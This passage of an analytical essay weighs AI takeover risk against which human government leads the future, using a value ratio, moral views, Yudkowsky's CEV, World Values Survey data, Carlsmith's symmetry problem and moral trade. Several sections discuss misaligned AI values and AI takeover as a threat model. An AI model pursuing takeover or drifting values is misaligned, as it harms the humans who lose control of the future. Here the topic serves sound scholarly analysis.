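In this model, any factor on which two rival governments score the same cancels out of R, just as the size of the future did, though the model's inventors don't discuss this. If both score 0.7 on four factors, and on the fifth the democracy scores 0.7 and the authoritarian state 0.35, the futures are worth 0.17 and 0.08, and R is 0.5. R would still be 0.5 if both scored 0.1 on the first four. If all governments made the same mistake about digital minds or population, every human-led future would be much worse, but R would not change.

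Differences that seem small can also compound if the value of a future is the product of several factors. If an authoritarian state did 10 per cent worse than a democracy on each of five factors, R would be 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the break-even risk in the usual example would be about 12 points. If value were instead the average of the factors, R would be 0.9 and the break-even risk 2.8 points.

### Which moral views make the target narrow

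Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if, on that view, very few likely futures are mostly great (they suggest fewer than 1 per cent), and they call the opposite kind *easygoing*. They assume here that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, and they treat whether people would steer towards it separately. They argue that nearly every plausible view is fussy.

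Linear views are fussy for two reasons. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. A near-best future would also have to put its resources to nearly the best possible use, which matters a great deal if the best uses are far better than ordinary ones.

The evidence on that last point is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second. Both are self-reports of human experience. Forethought also lists evidence on the other side, including signs that pleasant feelings grow only with the logarithm of whatever causes them. People in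 its straw polls generally refused a 50 per cent risk of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Forethought remains agnostic about whether the best uses are more than a thousand times better than other likely ones.

Forethought also warns that people wouldn't necessarily choose valueless arrangements of matter just because almost every possible arrangement has no value. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car either, but General Motors makes working cars.

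When comparing governments, this uncertainty matters more than the size of space. Suppose two governments settle equally many galaxies. One devotes 2 per cent of its resources to the best possible use, the other devotes 1 per cent, and both put the rest to ordinary uses. If the best use is a thousand times better than ordinary ones, R is 0.52 and the break-even risk is 14 percentage points. If it is only three times better, R is 0.98 and the break-even risk is about half a point. Neither government achieves a mostly-great future in either case.

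Bounded views look more promising for someone who thinks that most surviving futures come close to the best. But if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, distant alien civilizations probably make humanity's contribution tiny by comparison. Over such a small stretch the curve is almost straight, so the view behaves like a linear one. Whether this argument works depends on the shape of the curve. With the bounded formula W/(W + k), k at 10¹² and the two futures from before, R is 0.99 if nobody else exists and 0.50 if 10²⁰ good lives exist elsewhere. With the exponential formula, adding those distant lives shrinks both governments' contributions by the same factor, so R stays almost exactly 1. The argument therefore works against formulas in which value approaches the ceiling gradually, but not against the exponential formula, which best supports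 the case for ignoring politics.

Bounded views of the whole universe have a stranger implication. Under the gradual formula, a race against a rival government is worth either 0.3 or 15 points of added risk, depending on whether there are aliens whom nobody will ever meet. Forethought objects to this kind of dependence in general, and finds it absurd that the best action today could depend on how well ancient societies fared.

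One can avoid this by applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes and ignoring everyone else. The result then depends on how good and bad things combine. A view might cap the goods and the bads separately, then subtract. Suppose, with the exponential formula and k at 10¹², that one's own side produces 10¹⁴ good lives and 1 per cent as many lives (10¹²) that are as bad as the others are good. The goods score almost 1 and the bads score −0.63, for a total of 0.37. If the rival produces the same number of good lives but 2 per cent as many bad ones, its total is 0.14. That one extra percentage point of miserable lives makes R 0.37 and the break-even risk about 20 points, which is higher than on the linear view in the table.

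Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more extreme case. If common-sense utopia around one star already counts as mostly great, and if bad things count as much as good things, a civilization spread over 10²² stars loses at least half its value when one part in 10²² of its resources is used for bad ends. The same share of the world's present wealth, about $400 trillion, would be less than a ten-millionth of a dollar.

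Another kind of view subtracts bads from goods first and applies the ceiling to what is left. In the same example, both futures score almost 1, so the rival's extra suffering makes no practical difference. This is the only easygoing view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find, and they dislike it. On this view, a universe where a million galaxies of horror are balanced by enough galaxies of good is worth nothing, but adding one common-sense utopia around one star makes the whole mostly great. The view can also rank one option above another even when the lower-ranked option gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. If badness has no floor, it can favour extinction.

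They conclude that the easygoing position is a small share of the possible views, and not a very plausible one. But the number of variants of a view that philosophers can construct is no guide to how likely the view is. Linear views also imply things that almost everyone rejects, such as the 0.001 per cent gamble, and the easygoing view is the one that agrees with ordinary judgment about common-sense utopia.

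### What to do when unsure which view is right

Moorhouse and MacAskill try averaging three equally weighted views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the two bounded views, so its average value is about 0.53. Common-sense utopia would then be slightly better than a 50-50 chance of the best future or extinction.

The average assumes that the distance between extinction and the best future is equally large on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this with a thought experiment about cosmology. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was vastly bigger than they had thought. Under the equal-distance assumption, someone weighing the unbounded view against the bounded ones would have had to cut the unbounded view's weight in familiar choices to less than a billionth, merely because the best possible future had grown. Moorhouse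 and MacAskill think the unbounded view should count for more when all the options are better than extinction.

If that is right, it lowers R. Suppose one gives even odds to a bounded view on which the rival's future is as good as one's own and a linear view on which it is half as good. With equal stakes, R is 0.75. If the stakes are a hundred times as large on the linear view, R is about 0.505. But Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that reasonable methods give sharply different results. They compare a cautious option, with a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, to an ambitious one, with a 70 per cent chance of eutopia and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. Under one method the ambitious option is worse than extinction, under another the two options are about equally good, and under a third the ambitious option is much better.

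### MacAskill's estimate and what it shows

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts the chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent and the expected value of a surviving future below 10 per cent of the best feasible one. On his round figures of 80 and 10 per cent, making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as the best would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as making survival certain. If the chance of survival were 99 per cent and the average value 1 per cent, the ratio of 36 would rise to about 9,800.

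The ratio depends heavily on the assumed chance of survival. If that chance were also 10 per cent, the two gains would be equal, at 0.09 each, and someone like Soares would have little reason to put quality first. MacAskill adds that worlds that survive only because of a rescue are probably worse run than average. If they would achieve only 5 per cent of what is possible, certain survival would add 0.01 instead of 0.02.

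Nobody knows how to make a future perfect, though, and MacAskill calls the difficulty of improving quality the strongest argument against his position. He claims only that working on quality is in the same range of importance as working on survival. In comments on the philosopher Toby Ord's work, he names two beliefs that would make survival the more important aim: that value has a low ceiling that almost every civilization would reach, and that surviving civilizations are very likely to reach moral agreement. The series also claims that events this century will have lasting effects whose value people can predict, but Brobin thinks MacAskill offers no argument that they can predict it. Without one, a low average is regrettable but doesn't help people decide what to do.

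*Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely I* makes the more modest case that people who judge an action only by how much it adds to the chance of survival won't go badly wrong, but will overlook how the action affects the future if humanity survives.

MacAskill's 0.72 is the gap between the average future and a perfect one, so it can't settle the dispute about governments, neither of which would achieve a perfect future. Suppose his average of 10 per cent holds and each side has an even chance of leading. If both governments would achieve 10 per cent of the best future, R is 1 and no race is worth any added risk. If the democracy would achieve 12 per cent and the authoritarian state 8, the average is still 10 per cent and the gap is still 0.72, but R is 0.67. In that case, if the risk of catastrophe started at 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, a race that raised the democracy's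 chance of leading to 80 per cent would be worth up to 9.6 percentage points of added risk.

If the best future is a narrow target, dictatorship might even be better than democracy. Suppose a democracy would reliably compromise and achieve 10 per cent of the best future's value, while a dictator would have a 15 per cent chance of caring about exactly the right thing and would otherwise waste everything. On a linear view, the dictator's future would be worth 15 per cent in expectation and the democracy's 10 per cent. MacAskill nevertheless lists reducing the concentration of power among the most promising things to work on, so he must think a dictator's odds are worse than that. The comparison depends on how likely each kind of ruler is to try to find the best future.

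## Whether different civilizations would reach the same values on reflection

A dictator and a democracy might each find the best future if they looked for it. If both would reach the same future, it matters much less which of them leads. The hope that they would depends on reflection, which here means revising one's values with better information, more time and better reasoning. Values converge when people who start with different values reach the same ones through reflection.

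Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) splits this hope into three claims: that most people with power would come to agree, that they would agree on what is actually right, and that they would care enough to act on it. Any of these can be false while the others are true. A civilization could agree on mistaken values, or it could recognize its duties and neglect them, much as many people now believe they should give more to charity but don't.

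The claim about action requires an unusual motive. Forethought has in mind people who want to do whatever is best and would change course if they learned they were wrong about what that was. A woman who wants to help the poor may believe that this is best, but still carry on as before if she learned that something else was better.

Comparing two governments does not require all three claims, because a mistake that both share leaves R unchanged. But the argument that extinction outweighs every political difference also requires accuracy, because it assumes that any human-led future would keep nearly all of the future's potential value.

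### Asking what everyone would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a goal for a superintelligence, to be used once its builders knew how to give it one. The AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky preferred this to having the builders write down their own moral principles, which might be wrong, or having the AI simply do as people asked. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

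Yudkowsky named three things that should make the AI hesitate. *Spread* is high when nobody can predict which way a person's wishes would develop. *Muddle* is high when the wishes contradict each other, as with someone who would want a banana only if he didn't have one. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. The AI would act where the extrapolated wishes of many people agreed strongly and clearly. Strength would count as well as numbers, so a clear, strong preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a muddled one held by 60 per cent. Ruling out a bad future would take less agreement than steering towards a particular one. Where people's wishes diverged, the AI would leave the options open, and if they were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely.

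The plan therefore doesn't assume that everyone would converge, and Yudkowsky was unsure that they would. He worried that perhaps only 20 per cent of people would be nice, and that the other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone create conscious beings and torture them, or might rewrite the process to exclude the 20 per cent. He called this "a real possibility". His main safeguard was an off switch, possibly held by a judge who would review the outcome before the AI went ahead. He also accepted that different reasonable definitions of what people want might lead to different stable results, and he didn't mind which one humanity got as long as it was a "Nice Place to Live". This is a much weaker hope than everyone converging on the same values, but it would be enough to keep R high for anyone who shares his tolerance.

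One of his thought experiments applies to rival governments. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who have solved the technical problems and are afraid of ruining the future of Islam. To find their own errors, they ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. The only advice he might take is advice they would also accept from him, which is to distrust his present opinions, extrapolate what he would think if he knew more, and include the whole world in the extrapolation.

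If Washington and Beijing both followed that advice, R would be close to 1 even if Americans and Chinese never agreed, because the calculation would include the same eight billion people whoever built the machine. But the advice appeals only to people who fear they are wrong. Yudkowsky sets aside projects whose leaders just want to own the world, and says he doesn't know whether the others would have anything to fight over. A government that races because it distrusts its rival's values is unlikely to give the rival's citizens an equal say after winning.

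### A basin of attraction

Nick Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, pointed out that preventing existential catastrophe is only one of many ways to affect humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's remark about good enough civilizations approaching the best path was part of his reply to Beckstead. Forethought interprets this as the claim that a civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1 per cent of possible value would go on to achieve 90 per cent. It compares this to a planet's gravity, where an object that passes a critical point falls into orbit or hits the planet, and any other object escapes.

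Bostrom's remark covers only civilizations that are already good enough, and a dictatorship may not be. But Forethought says that a surprising number of people who read early drafts of its essay thought even a global dictatorship had a good chance of ending well, because the dictator would work out what makes a future valuable, come to care about it and mostly succeed in bringing it about.

Everything depends on how wide the basin is. It makes politics unimportant only if it catches bad governments almost as reliably as good ones.

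Forethought doubts that it would. It imagines an immortal dictator who holds all the power and faces no competitors who might force his society into one shape, so what happens next depends on his preferences. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If learning it would make him care, he might choose not to learn. The example shows that a dictator could miss the basin, but not how often dictators would. Someone who thinks that curiosity and conscience usually prevail can accept it and still give a dictator a 60 or even 90 per cent chance of reaching the basin.

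### What present agreement is worth

People with very different outlooks already agree on a lot. Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and some freedom to run their own life. Some moral disputes are about facts, as when two people disagree over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could settle many of these factual questions, and it might also be much better than people at moral philosophy. Bostrom has suggested that even the most celebrated philosophers are barely capable of doing philosophy.

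Forethought replies that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is weak evidence of shared final aims. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both build hospitals. But once technology can redesign minds, their goals diverge. The first may aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss with almost no desires, which the second would regard as close to worthless.

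Pressure to conform also makes agreement look deeper than it is. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Force and social pressure can change what people sincerely believe, but this is not evidence that they would have reached the same beliefs through free reflection.

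Most people have also done very little reflecting. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will have put them far apart. Forethought pictures moral reflection as at least partly a random walk of this kind. A little mathematics brings out something that the picture implies about nations. If two people start a distance d apart and each takes n steps of length 1 in random directions on a plane, the typical distance between them (the root mean square) is

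√(d² + 2n)

If reflection were a random walk, each person's values might move 1 unit per step, independently of everyone else's. If two Americans started 1 unit apart, and an American and a Chinese person started 10 units apart, the typical distances would be 4.6 and 11 after ten steps, and 141.4 and 141.8 after ten thousand. Americans who reflected for long enough would end up almost as far from each other as from people in China. Random reflection would therefore be a poor reason to prefer one's own government, or to expect much from either government.

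Better advice wouldn't necessarily make people's values converge, because people would choose their own advisers. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and owners of superintelligent AI could do the same. Many people would also refuse to act on the results of reflection. Forethought gives the example of a man buying his partner a birthday present. He suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, he would no longer see why his partner's interests should count for more than a stranger's. Most people in his position would still buy the present.

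### What surveys show about values changing

The World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative samples of adults around the world since 1981, is the usual source of evidence on whether the values of real populations converge. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its data to argue that economic development changes values in a regular way. As countries industrialise and later come to depend on knowledge work, their people move from traditional towards secular values, and from a concern with survival towards self-expression. Welzel's explanation is that wealth and security lead people to value freedom, which supports democracy. If he is right, people in a richer China should gradually come to think more like people in the West.

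The survey asked 40 questions about values in each of its first seven waves, which ran from 1981 to 2022. The 76 countries that took part at least twice supplied about 406,000 respondents. The spread of countries' average answers, which would shrink if their values were converging, grew on 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first and last waves it grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. In general, countries diverged most on questions that set individual freedom against obedience to a group.

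Values also diverged among the 33 countries that supplied data in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so the divergence doesn't come only from new countries joining the survey. But the trend is modest and has slowed. Most of the increase in divergence on the fastest-diverging questions came before the sixth wave, and those 33 countries were no more distinctive in the 2010s than in the 2000s.

The main cause is that rich Western countries became more tolerant while much of the rest of the world did not. On the seven questions where answers diverged most, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas moved towards individual freedom, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about level. Countries close to one another grew more alike. These trends suggest that the gap between China and the West on these questions has widened. The Asian average is a rough guide to China, but the survey also shows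 a consensus forming there around values that differ from those of countries like Sweden.

Hong Kong and Canada are a useful comparison because their incomes were similar throughout, at about $25,000 a head in 2000 and $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' average view of whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74, and Hong Kong's from 0.29 to 0.44. The gap widened from 0.20 to 0.30, but Hong Kong's final figure is close to Canada's first. The data therefore fit equally well with two societies on separate paths and with Hong Kong following Canada's path about twenty years behind. The gap almost closed on whether it is important for children to learn responsibility. The share who thought so rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada.

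A time lag can't explain every case. In Pakistan the share of people who thought children should learn obedience rose from 32 to 49 per cent, while in Australia it fell from 39 to 18.

The survey does not measure reflection directly. Respondents did not have extra time to think or better arguments, and their answers over forty years show the combined effects of wealth, politics, religion and migration. But the survey is evidence against the idea that wealth and contact between societies are enough to produce agreement.

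Even if values were converging worldwide, that would be weak evidence that different civilizations would reach the same values on reflection. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because of who industrialised first and who won the wars. If China had had the industrial revolution, modern values might be less individualistic, and if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be more authoritarian. Or liberal values may have spread because tolerant societies do better economically, an advantage that could disappear once human labour has no economic value. People who grew up with modern values would be likely to consider them an improvement in any case. Some past progress also depended on groups that suffered discrimination protesting, going on strike and persuading others. Chickens in factory farms can't do this, and engineers could design digital minds that never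 complained.

### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

Reflection could still work like science, in which people from every culture accept the same physics because there are facts to find. Moral realists think there are moral facts of this kind, true whatever anyone believes, while anti-realists think there aren't. Forethought argues that neither view makes all three parts of convergence likely at once.

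If moral realism is true, civilizations are more likely to agree on the right view but less likely to act on it. The moral truth need not suit human beings, and people might find it strange or even alien. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must be at least somewhat motivated not to do it. Even if they are right, people who fear the conclusion can avoid hearing the argument, as some now avoid lectures about charity. Externalists think that a person can accept a moral truth without being motivated by it at all, so a civilization could know what it should do and still not do it.

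If there are no moral facts, the difficulty is agreeing on what is right rather than caring about it. Forethought concentrates on subjectivism, the view that the right outcome is the one a person prefers, or would prefer after reflecting in a way they endorse. On this view, people have little trouble caring about what is right, since it already reflects their own concerns, but there is no reason for one person's answer to match another's.

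Forethought's argument against convergence is that ethics has many free parameters, meaning choices that neither logic nor evidence settles. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or machine produce those experiences most efficiently. There may be a vast range of experiences that nobody has ever had, and their shared human preferences would have to lead both people to the same needle in "an astronomical haystack". The method of reflection has free parameters too, such as how much to trust first intuitions, how much weight to give to simplicity, and how far to follow an argument away from one's starting views.

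The argument is strong if only a very narrow range of futures comes close to the best, as Forethought believes, because any difference in these parameters would then lose most of the value. It is weaker if many outcomes are nearly as good as the best, since two utilitarians who disagree slightly about happiness might each think the other's universe quite good. It also assumes that few people would act on the right view. If a minority did, bargains between groups with different values might recover much of the value that disagreement would otherwise lose.

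In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future below 1 per cent of what it might be. The arguments for convergence and for compromise through bargaining raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and he lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after closer study.

### Carlsmith's symmetry problem

Much of the fear of misaligned AI depends on the claim that slightly wrong values would ruin the future. Yudkowsky has long defended this claim. He argues that a mind that lacked only boredom might design a future that replays one excellent experience forever, and that a future without consciousness might be full of activity that nobody felt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* traces this fragility to extremal Goodhart, the idea that two goals may recommend the same actions in ordinary life but very different ones when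 a very powerful agent searches every possibility for the extreme of one of them. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines around San Francisco, which share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland but then run to opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and libertarians agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but each view, taken to its extreme, favors a universe that the others would find absurd.

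Carlsmith argues that the reasons for expecting AI values to diverge from ours on reflection also apply to differences between humans. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a mess of improvised parts whose final goals depend on exactly how they resolve their inner conflicts, but human minds are like that too. Yudkowsky says that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, so reflection could lead almost anywhere, which would be as true of people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with happy lives spent in a simulation, and Yudkowsky counts both among the single changes that would destroy all value. Utilitarians who want the most happiness and those who want only the least suffering are often similar people who read the same blogs, but at the extreme one group wants a universe full of bliss and the other wants an empty one. The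 values of selfish people differ even more, because each wants good things for a different person.

Applied consistently, the argument counts against everyone's values except one's own current ones, and even against those of one's later self, which a book or a love affair might have shifted slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. But the argument creates a problem for anyone who gives AI takeover a value of 0 because the AI's values would be slightly wrong and also puts R near 1 because rival humans' values are only slightly different. They need to explain why a small difference in values makes the future worthless in one case but hardly matters in the other.

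The obvious reason to expect people's values to be closer to one another than to an AI's is that humans share genes, bodies, brains and much of their upbringing, while an AI shares none of these in the same way. Carlsmith agrees that people are closer to one another, but objects that nobody has shown they are close enough, because the fragility argument includes no threshold below which a difference stops mattering. Humans might also converge on reflection, but he calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

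Grace offers a better explanation, which Carlsmith mentions only briefly. Yudkowsky's examples are rather unusual small changes, since taking consciousness out of the future removes something that nearly every good thing depends on. Value might survive most small changes and collapse under only a few. Nearly all humans' values include the crucial ingredients, so futures led by different humans would avoid that collapse. But an AI's values might include them too, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. Carlsmith observes that whatever makes differences between humans tolerable may also be evidence about how bad differences with AI systems would be.

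Yudkowsky's allies reply more impatiently that people are "fighting over the poisoned banana" when everyone is about to die. Carlsmith accepts that there are times to put such disputes aside. But this reply is about p and does not solve the symmetry problem.

Carlsmith is also wary of judging people's values by how much one would like the universe that would result if a given person became superintelligent, turned their motives into one consistent goal and rearranged the galaxies to suit it. Almost nobody does well on that test, though he thinks a great many people would do far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips. People currently live in peace without having identical goals, under laws, checks and balances that keep their neighbours from gaining unlimited power. He therefore sees the alignment problem as partly about the balance of power. He adds that balance isn't enough on its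 own, because a world divided among many AI systems that each wanted a different kind of office supplies would still be bad.

A reader who commented on the essay takes this further, arguing that if every additional agent with different values made the world worse for oneself, ordinary population growth would be bad, and it would be better to live among 800 million people than among 8 billion. Hardly anyone thinks so. The argument is convincing for a world in which many people trade and keep each other in check, though the reader concedes that things could go badly if AI systems were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. It is less reassuring about a single ruler who controls everything, because nothing would limit the damage his values could do.

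### Who would have to agree with whom

Forethought distinguishes three possibilities: that hardly anyone would converge with anyone else, that humans would converge with each other but not with AI systems or aliens, and that a good share of humans, AI systems and aliens would all converge. It also notes variants of the second in which the group that converges is one's nation or religion. The table compares futures under each possibility, judged by the values one person would hold after reflection.

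| Who would converge | A rival-led future | An AI takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardly anyone | About as disappointing as one led by one's own side | About as disappointing |
| Members of the same nation or culture | Much worse than one led by one's own side | Much worse |
| All humans, but not AI systems | About as good as one led by one's own side | Much worse |
| Humans and AI systems | About as good as one led by one's own side | Nearly as good, if the AI systems act on what they conclude |

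The claim that differences between human-led futures are tiny beside the loss from AI takeover depends on the third row. Many people believe this row, but Forethought thinks its arguments make it less plausible. It argues that shared human preferences are too weak to bring everyone to one narrow target. Anything strong enough to do so, such as very good arguments or something about the nature of good experiences, would probably attract other minds as well. This reasoning assumes a narrow target. If a future only has to be decent, shared biology might be enough to get most humans there and leave many AI systems outside, as Carlsmith's remark about paperclips suggests. That milder version of the third row would make R fairly high, but not as high as 0.99.

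People who want to race because the other side has worse values have to assume that reflection would bring people within each civilization to agree, but not people from different civilizations. This is an odd position. It requires American culture to be strong enough to bring hundreds of millions of very different Americans to the same conclusions, and Chinese people to be unable to reach those conclusions even with unlimited time and intelligence. Survey evidence gives the idea a little support, since values have grown more alike within regions, but agreement among neighbours now isn't evidence about where they would end up after reflection. The case for racing is much stronger if it rests on differences in institutions, because a ruler who prevents reflection can keep his country from converging with anyone.

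The first row seems to give people a reason to seize power, and MacAskill considers this implication. In this case, someone with a billionth of all power who multiplied it a hundredfold would raise the value of the future by about one part in a million. He argues that the same person could probably do more good in the last row, for example by raising humanity's chance of survival by over one part in a hundred thousand. But this argument depends on the person starting with almost no power. The ruler of a large state might go from a fifth of the world's power to all of it, so it would still be dangerous for rulers to believe the first row.

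Nobody can be certain which row is right, and even a small doubt about convergence can change the decision. Someone might set R at 0.1 if rival governments' values never converged and at 1 if they did, and value AI takeover at 0 in both cases. If the chance of convergence is 50 per cent, the average R is 0.55 and the break-even risk in the usual example is 13 percentage points. If the chance is 80 per cent, the break-even risk is 5 points. This person would have to be about 96 per cent sure of convergence to turn down a race that adds one percentage point of risk.

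Unequal stakes would shift the average, as they would with doubts about which moral view is right. If a future led by one's own side were worth ten times as much in the worlds where values converge, a 50% chance of convergence would give an average R of 0.92 and a break-even risk of only 2.2 points. MacAskill says he would probably care more about what happens in worlds with broad convergence, but he calls this reason "much more debatable" than his others.

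## What rulers with unlike values would do with vast wealth

Even if reflection never brought rulers to the same values, R could still be high. An authoritarian ruler might care mostly about himself and only a little about everyone else. But whole galaxies could provide so much more than he wants for himself that he might use nearly all of their resources to help others. People who think a dictatorship would turn out nearly as well as a democracy can still use this argument if they give up on convergence.

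### A ruler who is only slightly generous

Let x be the money a ruler spends on himself and y the money he spends on other people. His satisfaction is

U = f(x) + g(y)

The function f flattens because a tenth palace matters less to him than the first. The function g is a straight line because helping a second billion people matters to him as much as helping the first. He spends each dollar where it adds the most value.

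Suppose a very selfish ruler values spending x dollars on himself at f(x) = ln x and spending y dollars on others at g(y) = 10⁻¹² × y. An extra dollar for himself then adds 1/x, while an extra dollar for others always adds 10⁻¹². When he spends $1 million on himself, he values another dollar for himself a million times as much as a dollar for others, and at $1 billion he still values it a thousand times as much. At $1 trillion the two are equal, and he gives every further dollar to others. If he controlled $400 trillion, about the world's present wealth, he would give away 99.75 per cent of it.

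His wants might level off more slowly, or not at all. The table shows the share of his wealth he would spend on others under three versions of f, all of which make him equally selfish at $1 million.

| Wealth | f(x) = ln x | f(x) = 0.002√x | f(x) = 10⁻⁶ × x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $2 trillion | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| $400 trillion | 99.75% | 0 | 0 |
| $10²⁰ | almost 100% | 99% | 0 |

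The square-root ruler keeps everything until he has $10¹⁸, which is 2,500 times the world's present wealth. Someone who controlled a galaxy would presumably be far richer than that, so it hardly matters how quickly the value he gets from spending another dollar on himself declines, as long as it does. If it doesn't decline, no amount of wealth makes him generous.

### Wants that never run out

Forethought accepts that if people decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will go toward the desires that weaken most slowly as they are met. Those desires may have nothing to do with helping anyone. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. He might collect galaxies for their own sake or build ever more shrines to himself. Or he might want more galaxy-sized works of art than his rival has, and then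 no amount would be enough.

Long life may be the most ordinary want that could use up vast wealth. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* (2026), a critique of a plan for dividing up space, points out that extra mansions soon add little to a person's life, but extra years may keep adding to it. It also notes that a thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and that energy could power the computing that keeps a mind running. The critique concerns inequality between citizens, but a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would also have a use for every star.

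When a ruler has several wants that never flatten, he spends all his remaining wealth on the strongest. Add monuments to the first example, and suppose that each dollar spent on them adds 1.1 × 10⁻¹², which is 10 per cent more than a dollar spent on other people. The ruler now stops spending on himself at about $0.9 trillion and puts the rest into monuments, leaving nothing for other people. R therefore stays near 1 only if rulers' concern for others is the strongest of their unlimited wants and is aimed at the right things. A ruler who spent 99 per cent of a galaxy's resources on spreading his ideology or religion might sincerely believe that he was being generous.

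How the very rich behave today is some evidence of what such rulers would do. Forethought puts billionaires' combined wealth at around $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of that income. Richer people give hardly any larger share than others, and in rich countries they may give a smaller one. But this is weak evidence about someone who owns galaxies. The ruler in the first column of the table gives nothing until he has more than $1 trillion, so if the argument is right, people with a few billion should give little. Billionaires' low giving mainly counts against the hope that people run out of things to want at any level of wealth reached so far, and better technology will offer the rich more ways to spend money on themselves.

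The argument better supports a more modest conclusion. Suppose the ruler wants his subjects to be comfortable but doesn't care whether they are more than that. Common-sense utopia needs only about one star, and a ruler who wanted monuments everywhere else would lose very little by giving one up. If value has a low ceiling, his future is nearly as good as any other and R is close to 1. On a linear view, his future is nearly worthless. Vast wealth would also let a ruler who wanted cruelty inflict it while giving up little else.

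Competition might eventually move resources to more generous people. Those who care about others have a reason to save and invest, because they can help more people later, and people who save end up owning more than people who spend. But patient people can have any aims, including selfish ones. The process also takes a long time and doesn't work under a sole ruler, who has no competitors.

### Moral trade

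If several parties hold power, they can bargain. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) compares people with different moral views to two children who would each rather eat the other's packed lunch. The children can swap lunches, and the people can trade so that each thinks their own moral view is better satisfied. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering.

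In Forethought's main example, most people in a future society would be satisfied with common-sense utopia, and a smaller group are utilitarians. The two groups agree that the majority will take the Milky Way and the utilitarians will take every other reachable galaxy. If they had split the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally and never traded, the utilitarians would have achieved half of what they thought possible. With the bargain, they achieve all but one part in 20 billion of it, and the majority loses almost nothing because it had little use for the other galaxies.

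Groups can also gain because they care about different places, or because one wants things now and the other is willing to wait. Sometimes the same resources can serve both groups. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very happy and very wise.

Similar values can make trade harder. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, no activity satisfies both, and each has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Trade is even harder between two governments that each want to be the greatest power, because only one can be. Forethought thinks large gains from trade are unlikely between groups whose wants are linear and don't fade with time, unless they happen to find something like the happy, wise beings.

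A bargain also has to be enforceable. In an example from Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Earl, on Earth, agrees to run hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible) in return for Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, running copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl may look just like one running hedonium. If Andy cheats, Earl will have kept his side of the deal for two million years before he finds out. Superintelligent systems might be able to write unbreakable contracts, but they would need some presence at both ends.

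### One ruler or several

Moral trade also needs more than one party with something to offer. If a dictator owns everything and machines do all the work, his subjects have nothing to trade for concessions. Forethought therefore lists concentrated power among the main obstacles. Concentrating power also makes it less likely that anyone who holds it has the right values.

The share of the loss that comes from the missing trade is less obvious. Suppose value is linear in resources, and one person in a hundred has the right values and would act on them. If everyone owned an equal share of space and nobody traded, the future would achieve 1 per cent of the best possible value. If a single ruler, chosen at random, owned everything, there would be a 1 per cent chance of achieving all of it, so the expected value would be the same.

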